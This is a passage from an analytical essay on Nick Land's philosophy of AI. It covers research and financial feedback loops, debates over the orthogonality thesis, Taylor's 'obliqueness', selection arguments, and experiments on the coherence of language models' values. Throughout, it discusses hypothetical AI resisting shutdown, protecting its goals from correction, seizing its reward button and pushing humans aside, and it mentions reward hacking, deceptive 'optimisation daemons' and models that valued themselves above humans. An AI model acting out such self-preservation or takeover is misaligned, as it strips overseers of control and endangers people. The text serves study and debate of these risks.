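Land's circuit included money as well as machines, and Cunningham and colleagues add money to their model. In this financial loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. The loop's strength adds to that of the research loop. With invented numbers again, a research loop of 0.6 and a financial loop of 0.5 would together exceed 1 and sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The financial loop is slower, though, because building a data centre takes longer than copying a better algorithm.

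The feedback loop between capital and AI development already works for individual companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that the revenue of leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, while the world's supply of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found in May 2026 that revenue growth seemed to be speeding up, mainly because of Anthropic, but thought Anthropic might slow down now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Some of the money goes straight back into research. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August.

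There is much less evidence of a loop in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. AI companies also fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue, so much of the financial loop depends on expectations, as in the weak reading of Land's invasion from the future. If investors lost confidence, the financial loop could weaken even while the technology kept improving.

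Growth at this rate also cannot last long without a much larger economy. If AI companies spent 1 per cent of a country's output and tripled their spending every year, they would be spending more than its entire output by the sixth year. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, found that each step of AI progress has cost more than the one before. The financial loop can keep up with these costs only if each step also earns more than the last.

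### Links that pass through people, chips and power

People still direct the research. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. But this is changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and a 2026 model did so 64 per cent of the time.

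Chips limit how many ideas anyone can try. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing power for final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. If AI agents propose 10,000 ideas a week and a company has chips to test 100, another 10,000 ideas will add little, but better judgement about which 100 to test could add a lot. Economists have tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments, but the results are unclear. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

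Uneven progress can also slow the loop. Suppose that training a model involves two stages of 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them ten times faster. The total falls from 100 hours to 55. Even if that stage took no time, training would still take 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until it is limited by the stage that AI cannot improve.

Data may be one such stage. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write thousands of mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train on them. A new medical treatment can't be checked as quickly, because somebody has to try it on patients. The loop could therefore speed up in mathematics and programming well before it does elsewhere.

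Data centres also need land, electricity and official permission. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States after local opposition, according to *Economist* figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. So even if AI took over choosing what to research, people could still restrict the loop by limiting its chips, power and money. Those restrictions would take effect slowly, because cancelling a data centre reduces computing power only from the date it would have opened, while a better algorithm can run on existing chips the same day.

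## Land's argument that intelligence makes its own goals

The speed of AI progress does not show what a superintelligent machine would try to do. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such a machine could have almost any final goal, even a silly one. The usual example is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach, people included, into them. Land thought no real superintelligence would behave like this. In posts from about 2013 and 2014 on his blog Outside In, also called Xenosystems, he argued that a mind that powerful would examine its own goals, give up on paperclips and want to become more intelligent instead.

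The dispute bears on Land's whole theory. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the idea in his title, that capitalism and AI have the same end, had guided all his interests for twenty years. If planning minds come to value intelligence for its own sake, they match his picture of firms that grow in order to grow. Even if his argument about planning minds succeeds, he would still need to show that capital is such a mind.

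### Drives as the only real purposes

Land's account of what intelligent beings actually want is in "Against Orthogonality". Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a critical blog post, reproduces the main passage, which amounts to three steps:

1. Some values belong to intelligence itself. These are the instrumental drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.
2. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth, as when a muscle gets bigger with use.
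3. So these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

The first step of the argument is only half right. Without the goal of playing chess, or some other goal, Omohundro's robot would have no reason to acquire computing power or even to stay switched on. The drives therefore come from having a goal and being able to plan for it. An agent will also override them when they conflict with its goal. Parents sometimes die to save their children, and Armstrong remarked that an AI that was accumulating power would stop if it found a better way of achieving its goals.

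In *Anthropol*, an unsigned summary of lectures he gave in 2015, Land argues that an intelligence explosion requires a machine that keeps trying to become more intelligent, and that making paperclips does not make it more intelligent. The paperclip maximiser therefore seems to have two unrelated motives, and Land called it the "crummiest and most defective monster" in the tradition.

But greater intelligence can help a machine make paperclips, even if making paperclips does not make it more intelligent. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips will run for ten years and can make 1 million a year. If it spends the first year redesigning itself, it can make 10 million in each of the other nine. It redesigns itself because that raises the total from 10 million to 90 million. In the tenth year, another redesign would mean making 10 million fewer paperclips, with no time left to benefit, so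 it makes paperclips. A machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would keep redesigning itself. Both machines would redesign themselves in the first year, so early behaviour is poor evidence for either view.

In "More Thought", Land wrote that intelligence "has to be a value for itself" if it is to become anything. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives a reason to doubt that thinking brings its own motives. He argues that desire belongs to living things, in which thinking and physical activity are inseparable, and that simulated agents have no motivation of their own. He thinks we should therefore expect *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. If he is right, a machine could become far more intelligent without starting to want anything. It could still be dangerous, because it could act to prevent a shutdown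 without feeling any desire to do so.

### Sex, curiosity and money

Sex fits the second step well. Animals that wanted to mate left more offspring, and people now want sex whether or not they want children, so something that was useful for reproduction has become an end in itself. But no animal began with the goal of leaving offspring and then chose sex as a means. Land's second step is about what is useful under selection, as sex was, but his conclusion is about what is useful to a mind that plans, as the robot's drives are.

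The example also counts against Land's conclusion. The desire for sex is not one of Omohundro's drives, and it gets in the way of many goals. If hypertrophy made it a final value, at least one final value is not an instrumental drive. The taste for sugar and grief for the dead probably have similar histories. Land's explanation of where such values came from does not make them less real.

Curiosity is a better example for Land's argument. An animal that explores learns where the food and the predators are, and knowledge helps with almost any goal. People have taken curiosity far beyond what is useful, for example by studying galaxies that nobody will visit. Something very like an instrumental drive has become an end, but it is still one end among several, since astronomers also care about things like their families and hobbies.

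Money shows that a means can become an end within one lifetime, even when somebody chose it deliberately. In a 2013 post called "Monkey Business", Land described modern history as a reversal of this kind, in which tools adopted for other purposes came to dominate society. Pollack sets out the opposing view, that people eat to stay alive, not for the sake of eating, and that an economy similarly exists to relieve hunger and give people more freedom. A miser who has forgotten what the money was for is evidence that Land's reversal happens. But many people who become rich retire early or give money away, so means do not always become ends. The miser also has a human brain, which forms habits easily, and a machine may not work that way.

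Engineers, unlike nature, can also write a goal down. Armstrong describes a classical design in which a program predicts the results of its possible actions, scores them with a formula, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The same planning would work with any formula the engineers put in, so nature's record is weak evidence about machines that people design. But Armstrong admits that many designs, including neural networks, do not keep the goal separate from the planning, and today's leading AI models are neural networks.

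In "Stupid Monsters", Land replied that makers cannot fix the goals of what they make. He pointed out that evolution favoured people who spread their genes, yet people use contraception, and that Moses gave his followers laws they did not keep in the long run. Many researchers who fear AI also use the example of evolution, because it suggests that a machine may not acquire the goal its makers intended. But it does not suggest that the machine would choose intelligence instead. Most couples who use contraception never aimed to have as many descendants as possible, so they have not given up that goal. They are pursuing what they do want, and few of them use contraception in order to become more intelligent.

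Land also claimed that a purpose higher than the drives can only be sought outside nature, and that the search is hopeless. Pollack, who thinks a higher purpose would have to come from God, objects that Land cannot know the search is hopeless. Land can also be answered without religion. Love for one's children is as natural as the wish to survive, so if nature is the only source of purposes, intelligence has no special rank among them. Pollack says that in a world without higher purposes he would be free to choose his own, and he sides with the "monkeys", Land's term for people and their ordinary concerns.

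### Gandhi and the pill

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and foresees that the pill would lead him to kill them. Yudkowsky thought an AI would resist changes to its final goal for the same reason.

In "Will-to-Think", Land replaced this pill with one that would make Gandhi far more intelligent. It might also change his values, even radically, and he cannot predict how, because only someone who has taken the pill can think the change through. Land called the desire to take it the *will-to-think*. He argued that Gandhi can refuse the pill only if he trusts something more than intelligence to guide him in doing right, a position Land considered "self-destructively contradictory".

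Land seems to reason that Gandhi needs a reason to prefer his present values, and he can find one only by thinking. The pill would help him think better, including about this question. So if he refuses it, he relies on thinking to justify turning down a greater ability to think. Land added that people who agree to think about whether to obey the will-to-think have already decided to obey it.

This is partly right, because anyone who refused every change of values that thinking might cause would have to stop thinking. A student from a strict religious family may lose her faith at university and be glad of it later. If her parents kept her at home to protect her faith, they would also keep her ignorant.

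But using reason does not commit anyone to valuing it above everything else. A campaigner who drives to a meeting against a new motorway depends on roads without believing that more roads are always better. Gandhi can likewise depend on thinking and also care whether people live or die without contradicting himself, because he is not arguing that thinking is worthless.

Land's pill makes Gandhi better at working out what is true, but it may also change what he cares about. A client can trust a cleverer lawyer to know more law, but should not rely on her advice if she might start working for the other side. Asking Gandhi afterwards would not help, because he would probably approve of his new values whatever they were, just as he would approve of killing after taking Yudkowsky's pill. The student, by contrast, considered the arguments one at a time and could have rejected any of them. Gandhi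 cannot find out beforehand whether good reasons or a side effect of the pill would change his mind.

Gandhi also has more options than the simple yes or no that Land presented. He could try a smaller dose, wait to see what happened to other people, look for a drug with less effect on values, or spend ten years studying ethics first. Land might reply that all of these involve thinking and so obey the will-to-think, but in that case obeying it does not require anyone to take the pill.

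In the Triple Ampersand essay, Negarestani criticised positions that make themselves immune to reasons, and Land's will-to-think is open to the same criticism. Anyone who argues against it is thinking, so Land can treat the objection as agreement. No argument could then count against his claim, which is a reason to distrust it.

In his 2015 lectures, Land tried a more formal approach. Orthogonality treats intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, and Land looked for something that would not fit on it. He based his approach partly on a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose someone claims to have listed every decimal between 0 and 1. A critic can construct a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list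 was incomplete.

Land thought the will-to-think was similarly missing from the graph, because it is both an ability and a motive. But the graph includes it at the point that combines high intelligence with the goal of becoming more intelligent. Bostrom can agree that such a mind is possible. To refute him, Land would have to show that very intelligent minds with other goals are impossible.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

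Defenders of orthogonality usually answer Land in two steps. They first argue that a drive does not become a final goal just because it is useful for every goal. In Pollack's example, someone who wants to read *Hamlet* has to learn to read, but she may still care only about the play. Land ended "Will-to-Think" by claiming that whatever people consistently want leads through Pythia, his name for a superintelligent oracle, and therefore "what we really want, is Pythia". Negarestani's remark about needing oxygen to write counters this inference.

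The second step is that an agent that foresees losing its goal has a reason to prevent the loss. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers a redesign that would make it much more intelligent but leave it caring only about thinking. It has to judge the redesign by its current goal, and it predicts that few paperclips would result, so it rejects the redesign or looks for one without that effect. Greater intelligence should make it better at spotting redesigns that would change its goal. Protecting one's goal is also one of Omohundro's drives, although Land did not list it in "Against Orthogonality". If the drives are the only real purposes, then goal protection is one of them, and it works against the change he predicted.

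"Pythia Unbound" concerns an oracle of this kind, a machine that only answers questions. Its builders reward it for good answers by pressing a button. To keep the rewards coming, it takes control of the button and removes every threat to it, even the eventual expansion of the sun. Land cheered the machine on but did not believe it would keep serving a button. The machine would need some other standard to see the button as the ridiculous goal it appears to be, and in the story it has none. If it also valued understanding, it might find the button ridiculous, but that value would need a source too.

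Armstrong offers two further pieces of evidence that intelligence does not determine goals. The first is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given about as well as any agent could. Nothing in the description would make the agent stop pursuing a trivial reward. AIXI shows that a highly intelligent agent with a trivial goal is a coherent idea, but no computer can run it. The second is that brilliant scientists have had very different politics and morals. Robert Oppenheimer was on the left and John von Neumann on the right. The evidence from scientists is modest, because they differ from one another in intelligence far less than a superintelligence would differ from them.

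The rebuttal explains why a machine would try to protect its goal, but the machine might fail. It may be no better than Gandhi at predicting what a cleverer version of itself would want. Its goal may also be unclear. For example, a paperclip maximiser that learned more physics might have to decide whether a clip the size of a molecule counts. Jessica Taylor later made such problems central to her view. Training can also change a machine's goals before it can resist. So goals may well drift as intelligence grows, but they could drift in many directions, and Land's argument requires them all to drift towards intelligence.

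### Which mind would win

Land also replied that refusal of the will-to-think could not last, because minds that refused it would fall behind those that accepted it. He asked of the two groups, "Who's going to win?" This argument does not depend on what a machine ought to want.

Suppose two machines start out equally capable, and every upgrade makes a machine 10 per cent more capable. One installs twenty upgrades in a year. The other checks each upgrade for effects on its goal, so it installs only ten. By the end of the year, the first machine is about 6.7 times as capable as it was at the start, and the second about 2.6 times.

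This is Land's best argument, because it requires little more than competition and some disadvantage to being careful. It still depends on several assumptions. The first is that the careful machine doesn't have too long a head start, since it could then become a singleton and stop its rivals before they caught up. The second is that checking upgrades sets a machine back more than it helps, although an unchecked upgrade might also make the machine worse at its work. The third is that the machine's goal is a real handicap. But a paperclip maximiser with a dangerous rival would probably postpone making paperclips and put all its resources into defence, since it could make none after a defeat.

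Competition also rewards winning rather than thinking. A machine that loved thinking for its own sake might work on prime numbers and lose to a less intelligent rival that bought up the power stations. In his lectures, Land argued that natural selection had tied animals' intelligence to reproduction, and that machines would be free of this constraint unless engineers built it in. But if machines compete, selection will also favour those that use their intelligence to survive and spread, so the winner might be no freer than animals are to think about whatever it liked.

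The argument does give Gandhi a reason to take the pill if his enemies are taking it. But that reason is based on danger, and the same danger would give everyone a reason to agree that nobody should take it. Whether such an agreement could hold depends on the people making it, and the nature of intelligence does not settle that.

### The consequence for humans

Land denied that a superintelligence would keep a trivial goal, but he did not deny that it would displace humans. When some critics objected that humanity is doomed if AI follows only its own drives, he answered, correctly, that this does not make his claim false. Lê, in *Spirit in the Crypt*, describes Land's philosophy as confronting people with their coming extinction. A machine whose only goal was to think better would still need matter and energy for its computers, so it would have much the same reasons as the paperclip maximiser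 to push people aside. Land's argument therefore does not support the hope that AI will be too intelligent to harm people.

The two views have different implications for safety work. If Bostrom is right and a capable machine protects its final goal, engineers have to give it a good one before it can resist correction, and that goal could then last. If Land is right, the machine would lose even a good goal as it became more intelligent. People could then keep control only by limiting its intelligence, and Land expected that to fail. If goals drift in no fixed direction, the machine might also lose a good goal, but the machine that replaced people might not even value thinking, the one thing Land hoped would survive them.

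## Later versions of the argument: Taylor on entangled values, lumpenspace on selection

Land's arguments showed at most that a machine's goals might change as it became more intelligent, but his conclusion also required all machines' goals to change in the same direction. In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, defended the idea that goals change with intelligence, without claiming that they all change in the same direction. In 2026 a blogger who writes as lumpenspace argued that competition between machines would push their goals in the direction Land had described.

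### Four claims about intelligence and goals

Taylor thought that people use the word "orthogonality" for claims of very different strength. She took two of them from Yudkowsky and set two others against them:

- *Weak orthogonality*: for any goal, an agent of any intelligence that pursues it could exist.
- *Strong orthogonality*: such an agent need be no more complicated or difficult to build than the goal itself requires.
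- *Diagonality*: as intelligence increases, final goals converge on a single point. Taylor wrote this definition on Land's behalf, because he spoke of a diagonal without defining it.
- *Obliqueness*: strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false. Greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but it does not lead every agent to the same values.

Taylor explained strong orthogonality in terms of program length. Suppose a general planner takes a million lines of code and a description of paperclips takes a thousand. If strong orthogonality is true, a brilliant paperclip maximiser should take about 1,001,000 lines. If it needs another half a million lines to stop its growing knowledge from changing its goal, strong orthogonality is false. Weak orthogonality would still be true, because the longer program exists.

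The difference matters for forecasting because an awkward combination of intelligence and goal is less likely to arise than a natural one. Taylor therefore argued mainly against the strong version.

### Limited minds and consistent preferences

In standard decision theory, an ideal agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and a *utility*, a number for how much it values something, to every outcome. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The theory allows any utilities, which seems to support orthogonality. Taylor objected that no real agent can do this calculation in a complicated world. Orthogonality is a claim about every level of intelligence, so it has to cover agents that take shortcuts.

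Such agents often have inconsistent preferences. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap her drink for one she prefers. After three swaps, she has paid three pennies and has the drink she started with. A more intelligent agent should notice this and change its preferences. Taylor concluded that highly intelligent agents tend to have consistent preferences, which strong orthogonality does not allow for.

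This connection between intelligence and values is real but limited. The woman can solve her problem by reversing any one of the three preferences, and consistency does not determine which. Likewise, an agent that wants only paperclips can be as consistent as one that wants only staples. The argument therefore supports obliqueness but not Land's position.

Some goals also require a minimum of intelligence. Taylor remarked that animals that can't do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. A related post, *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, extends the point to superintelligence. Any agent is smaller than its world, so it has to simplify the world to think about it, and some concepts will be too large for it. But Armstrong had already excluded goals that are too complex to use, and making paperclips is not too complex.

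### How beliefs and values can trade places

Taylor also argued that an observer cannot always distinguish an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose a street trader has to choose tonight what to sell tomorrow, and she thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Umbrellas will earn her 10 pounds if it rains, sunglasses will earn her 8 pounds if the sun shines, and either will earn her nothing in the other weather. Her expected earnings are 5 pounds from umbrellas and 4 pounds from sunglasses, so she chooses umbrellas.

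A second trader thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, so its probability is 2/3. But she cares half as much about money on rainy days as on sunny ones, so 10 pounds in the rain counts as 5. For her, umbrellas are worth 2/3 × 5, or 3.33, and sunglasses are worth 1/3 × 8, or 2.67, so she also chooses umbrellas. Both of her totals are two thirds of the first trader's, and would be whatever the goods earned. The two women would therefore always make the same choice, although they have different beliefs and values.

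The trick works because an agent's choices depend only on each world's probability multiplied by the utility of what happens there. If we raise the probability of some worlds by any factor, divide the utilities in those worlds by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the ranking of actions does not change.

The argument requires utility to depend on the world as well as on what the agent receives. If a pound must be worth the same to the trader whether or not it rains, her choices can reveal how likely she thinks rain is. Taylor doesn't address this requirement in her derivation. She defines utility as a function of the outcome alone, but her adjusted formula also refers to the world, so the outcome has to include a record of the world it occurred in.

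Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence. Taylor argued that if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, values are probably not independent of it either. She considered this weaker than her argument from limited minds, because part of an agent's beliefs might also stay fixed as it learned.

Another reason for caution is that an observer who knows it rains on half of all days has grounds to prefer the first description of the trader, since beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence and tastes are not. This does not help where there are no records, as with the outcome of a unique event. But engineers can also look inside a machine, and if they built it with separate tables for probabilities and utilities, they know which is which.

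Taylor found the same swap of beliefs for values in one of Yudkowsky's arguments for orthogonality. Yudkowsky imagined an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip. People would easily work out how to make a great many, he argued, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could too. Taylor accepted this, but pointed out that more intelligent people would revise their beliefs about the alien, such as whether it would really pay. That is true of people who want the money, but a machine that simply wants paperclips has no belief about an alien to revise.

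### Goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world

A goal has to be about something, so it depends on the agent's *ontology*, meaning what the agent thinks exists. Taylor argued that intelligent agents replace their ontologies with more accurate ones, and that goals formed in terms of an old ontology may not fit the new one.

Suppose a machine's goal is for two bells on distant planets to ring at the same moment. It then discovers relativity, which implies that observers moving at different speeds will disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so the "same moment" in its goal does not exist. It could use clocks on Earth, but its original goal doesn't specify that. Taylor thought paperclips would eventually raise similar problems, because they are a natural category at about the human level of intelligence but a less natural one in fundamental physics.

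Researchers have looked for a general way to translate old goals into new ontologies. Taylor compared the difficulty to matching a mistaken plan of a house to the real building. Everything on a plan that only leaves out detail still corresponds to something in the house, but a plan with missing rooms and misplaced doors has to be stretched to fit. Taylor argued that choosing the translation with the least distortion would require a measure of distortion, and that the choice of measure would itself be a preference.

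She had worked on the problem for some time and doubted that it had a satisfactory solution. As one commenter told her, this is only weak evidence that there isn't one. The argument also applies to some goals more than others. The bell-ringing machine has to reinterpret its goal, but it still ends up ringing bells. A goal that engineers stated in accurate physical terms from the start might need no translation.

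### A betting market for mathematics

Taylor's most technical argument concerns *logical induction*, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which computer programs trade bets on the statements, and a theorem prover settles each bet when it proves or refutes the statement. The price of a bet serves as the statement's probability, and more programs join the market over time. A bet that some distant digit of pi is 7 might start at a tenth of its payout, because there are ten possible digits, then rise to the full payout or fall to zero when the prover determines that digit.

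Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute, so bets on those statements never settle. The market may end up giving such a statement any of a range of probabilities, and two markets with different programs can therefore disagree for ever. Taylor took this as evidence against diagonality. But these prices also keep moving for a long time, because the programs are not told in advance which bets will never settle, and they can profit whenever the price of one statement is inconsistent with the prices of others.

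She then imagined adding statements about value to the market, such as "this outcome is better than that one". The prices of these statements would also change as the market calculated more, but they would not necessarily reach one correct answer. The system would have no separate part that kept its values constant while its beliefs improved.

An engineer could avoid this by keeping the goal outside the market and using the market only to make predictions. Taylor answered that such simple divisions tend to fail in powerful systems. A machine that searches enormous numbers of programs for good predictors might find one that has aims of its own and could distort its predictions to gain influence. Researchers call such programs *optimisation daemons*. One commenter was confident that engineers could design something like an immune system against them.

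Neither side has much evidence, because logical induction needs far too much computing power for practical use. The argument about daemons also supports a different conclusion from the one Taylor wanted. A daemon that took control would show that the designers had failed to protect their goal, but its own goal might still be completely independent of its intelligence.

### Whether alignment matters less if values are oblique

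Taylor compared the influence of intelligence on values to a current that carries a boat. The crew cannot ignore it, but they can still steer. She guessed very roughly that intelligence and values were 3 degrees apart on the graph, which would put her close to Land. She admitted that she did not know what the number measured, and one commenter preferred a figure of 60 degrees.

Another commenter objected that obliqueness leaves the case for *alignment*, the work of giving AI systems suitable goals, as strong as before. If superintelligent machines can end up with different values, and people could accept only some of those values, it still matters which machines people build. Yudkowsky's circle had also long recognised that values might change with reflection. Yudkowsky himself proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

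Taylor disagreed. She thought nobody could give a superintelligence the values people already have, because those values would not survive the necessary translation. She concluded that people have less influence over the distant future than Yudkowsky supposed, and she preferred to think about modest increases in intelligence and how to limit the changes they bring. She also warned that attempts to control the whole future, such as communism, have a mostly bad reputation.

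Her reply gives a reason to expect less from alignment, but she conceded that obliqueness does not remove the stakes. If one machine would let people live and another would not, a small influence over which gets built could matter a great deal. The commenter also favoured keeping options open, for example by pausing AI development, until people understood these questions better. A pause does not require anyone to know which values they would eventually hold.

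### Possible minds and likely minds

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), lumpenspace accepts that intelligence does not make a machine moral and that very strange minds are possible, but disputes the expectation that a machine which keeps improving itself will retain a simple goal it happened to acquire in training.

Lumpenspace's essay separates *logical orthogonality*, the claim that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, from *empirical orthogonality*, the claim that such goals are still a plausible result after real training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace accepts the logical claim but denies the empirical one. The essay agrees with Taylor that beliefs and values are mixed together, but adds that they tend to develop in a particular direction because, as Land had argued, machines that value greater intelligence for its own sake should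 outcompete the others.

Several readers replied that orthogonality was never a claim about which minds would win. Yudkowsky's versions are about what a designer who understood intelligence could build. One critic said it was "trivially false" that competition would make every goal equally likely.

Some people use the term "orthogonality thesis" more loosely, however. In one online poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In another poll, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that lumpenspace was arguing against something some people believe. Defenders of the original thesis can agree with much of the essay and still hold that an AI company might build a dangerous machine with a simple goal.

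### The cost of carrying a fixed goal

According to lumpenspace, keeping a goal such as making paperclips burdens a machine. It has to keep the concept of a paperclip usable as its understanding of the world changes, keep pursuing the goal after discovering that it was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It must also learn enough science to compete and defend itself against rivals.

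As with the machine that checked its upgrades, even a small handicap compounds. Suppose two machines start with equal resources. The first grows by 10 per cent per period, while the second uses a little of its resources on its goal and grows by 9 per cent. After 100 periods the first has about 2.5 times as much as the second, and after 500 periods about 96 times.

The gap disappears if the second machine postpones its goal, as a paperclip maximiser with a dangerous rival probably would, and also grows by 10 per cent. The essay replies that a machine might do this for a while and still lose its goal through long reflection and repeated changes to itself. That may happen, but it is a claim about how minds work, and compound growth does not support it. If competition never ended, though, the machine would postpone its paperclips for ever. Its goal would survive without affecting anything, and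 an observer could not distinguish this machine from the one that loved intelligence.

The gap also doesn't matter if one machine ends the competition early. After 10 periods, the faster machine is less than 10 per cent ahead. If the slower one had started with twice as much, it would stay ahead for about 75 periods and could use that time to disable its rival. The author calls this the real crux, and answers that a machine without rivals would still have to repair itself, police its copies and watch for new threats. These tasks take intelligence, but the machine could use it to protect a simple goal as easily as any other.

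It is also unclear whether most of the listed disadvantages are specific to machines with simple goals. Every competitor has to learn science and defend itself. A machine that values intelligence also has to maintain a concept, because it must decide whether speed, breadth or mathematical insight counts as more intelligence. And learning where a goal came from doesn't necessarily weaken it. One commenter said he knows his values are an accident of evolution and cares about them anyway.

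Human history gives the argument some support. lumpenspace points out that brains shaped by the search for food and mates built particle accelerators and rockets, so a drive that evolution fitted to one small task can take very general forms. But the essay also mentions that the same brains produced monasteries, chess clubs and concern for animals. People's goals spread in many directions as their abilities grew, which fits Taylor's view better than Land's.

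### Ants, and the price of thinking

One commenter on the essay objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, because they suit their environments so well. Ant-like programs might do even better, since small programs can reproduce using almost no resources and copy useful techniques from competitors much more reliably than animals can through DNA. Huge numbers of simple, varied programs might then outcompete a few highly intelligent ones.

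The author replied that ants are not competing with people to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This reply is convincing when the cleverer side can find its opponents and act against all of them at once. It is less convincing for bacteria, which have repeatedly evolved resistance to antibiotics in the roughly eighty years that people have had them.

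Thinking also uses energy, as another commenter pointed out, so selection removes any intelligence that doesn't gain enough to make up for what it uses. A brilliant machine that uses as much energy as ten simple ones has to achieve more than ten times as much as each of them. Intelligence has often met this test by opening up new resources, which is how humans came to control so much of the Earth. But if the supply of new resources eventually ran out, the winners might be self-copying probes just clever enough to spread and consume whatever they found. Taylor expected a mixture of simple and intelligent systems, because a large fleet with a poor strategy can lose.

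### Experiments on the values of language models

The essay lists results that would count against its author's view:

- More capable models keep the literal targets of their training through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Machines that modify themselves protect the goals they inherited.
- Agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.
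- Reflection does not unsettle narrow goals in people or in machines.

The author would also find the argument much less comforting if a single machine locked in a simple goal before competition could act on it.

No published experiment settles these questions, but some researchers have tested whether language models have stable values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took pairs of statements from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which state of the world they preferred. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

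They then tried to fit a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, each utility varies around an average, so a language model's answers can vary too. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time. The more closely the fitted utilities match the language model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

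Larger models fitted it better, expressed more definite preferences, and had fewer cycles like the one with the tea, coffee and juice. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were cycles, compared with the quarter that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. They also reported troubling preferences, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

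The result fits Taylor's argument that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. But it is not evidence that models' values converge, because two models can both be consistent and have opposite preferences. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) also doubted that the models were as coherent as they seemed. They drew on an objection from philosophy that one can often fit utilities to a fixed set of choices without learning how the agent would choose in new cases.

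Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences are coherent. For example, if a model prefers protecting 100 hectares of forest to opening a museum, it should also prefer protecting 200 hectares to opening the museum. With the help of Claude Opus 4.6, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

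On average, the 16 model set-ups tested passed in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Scores ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a model without the usual training after its first stage, to 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 with time to reason. The models for which this was measured picked the better version about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two directly, so the failures were not due to confusion about which was better.

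Model size did not explain the differences. With reasoning switched off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Switching reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6, but lowered the score of another company's model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7. These results count against a simple link between size and coherence. They count less clearly against a link between intelligence and coherence, because companies often train small models on the output of larger ones.

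The test is strict, since a fall from 50 to 45 per cent at a single step is enough to fail. Most models did choose better versions more often overall. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that chose the museum every time, however much forest was on offer, would pass. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little between the worst and best versions.

The models were also much more coherent on some subjects than others. Those that reasoned passed 89 per cent of the tests about life and species, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human disagreements in the texts they learned from, in which case a lack of intelligence would not explain all of their inconsistency.

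*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) bears more directly on whether values last. It reports that highly capable models have tightly concentrated values, while smaller or less thoroughly trained models have more scattered ones. But successive releases in the same family had different values, which the paper attributes to repeated training and alignment work.

This resembles Taylor's combination of greater order and continued change, but the data cannot separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of training. The companies changed the models' values from outside, and they gave the most capable models the most training in how to behave. To test lumpenspace's prediction, researchers would have to let copies of a model with different starting goals choose their own further training, and see whether they all came to prefer becoming more intelligent.

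## Effective accelerationism and the argument from thermodynamics

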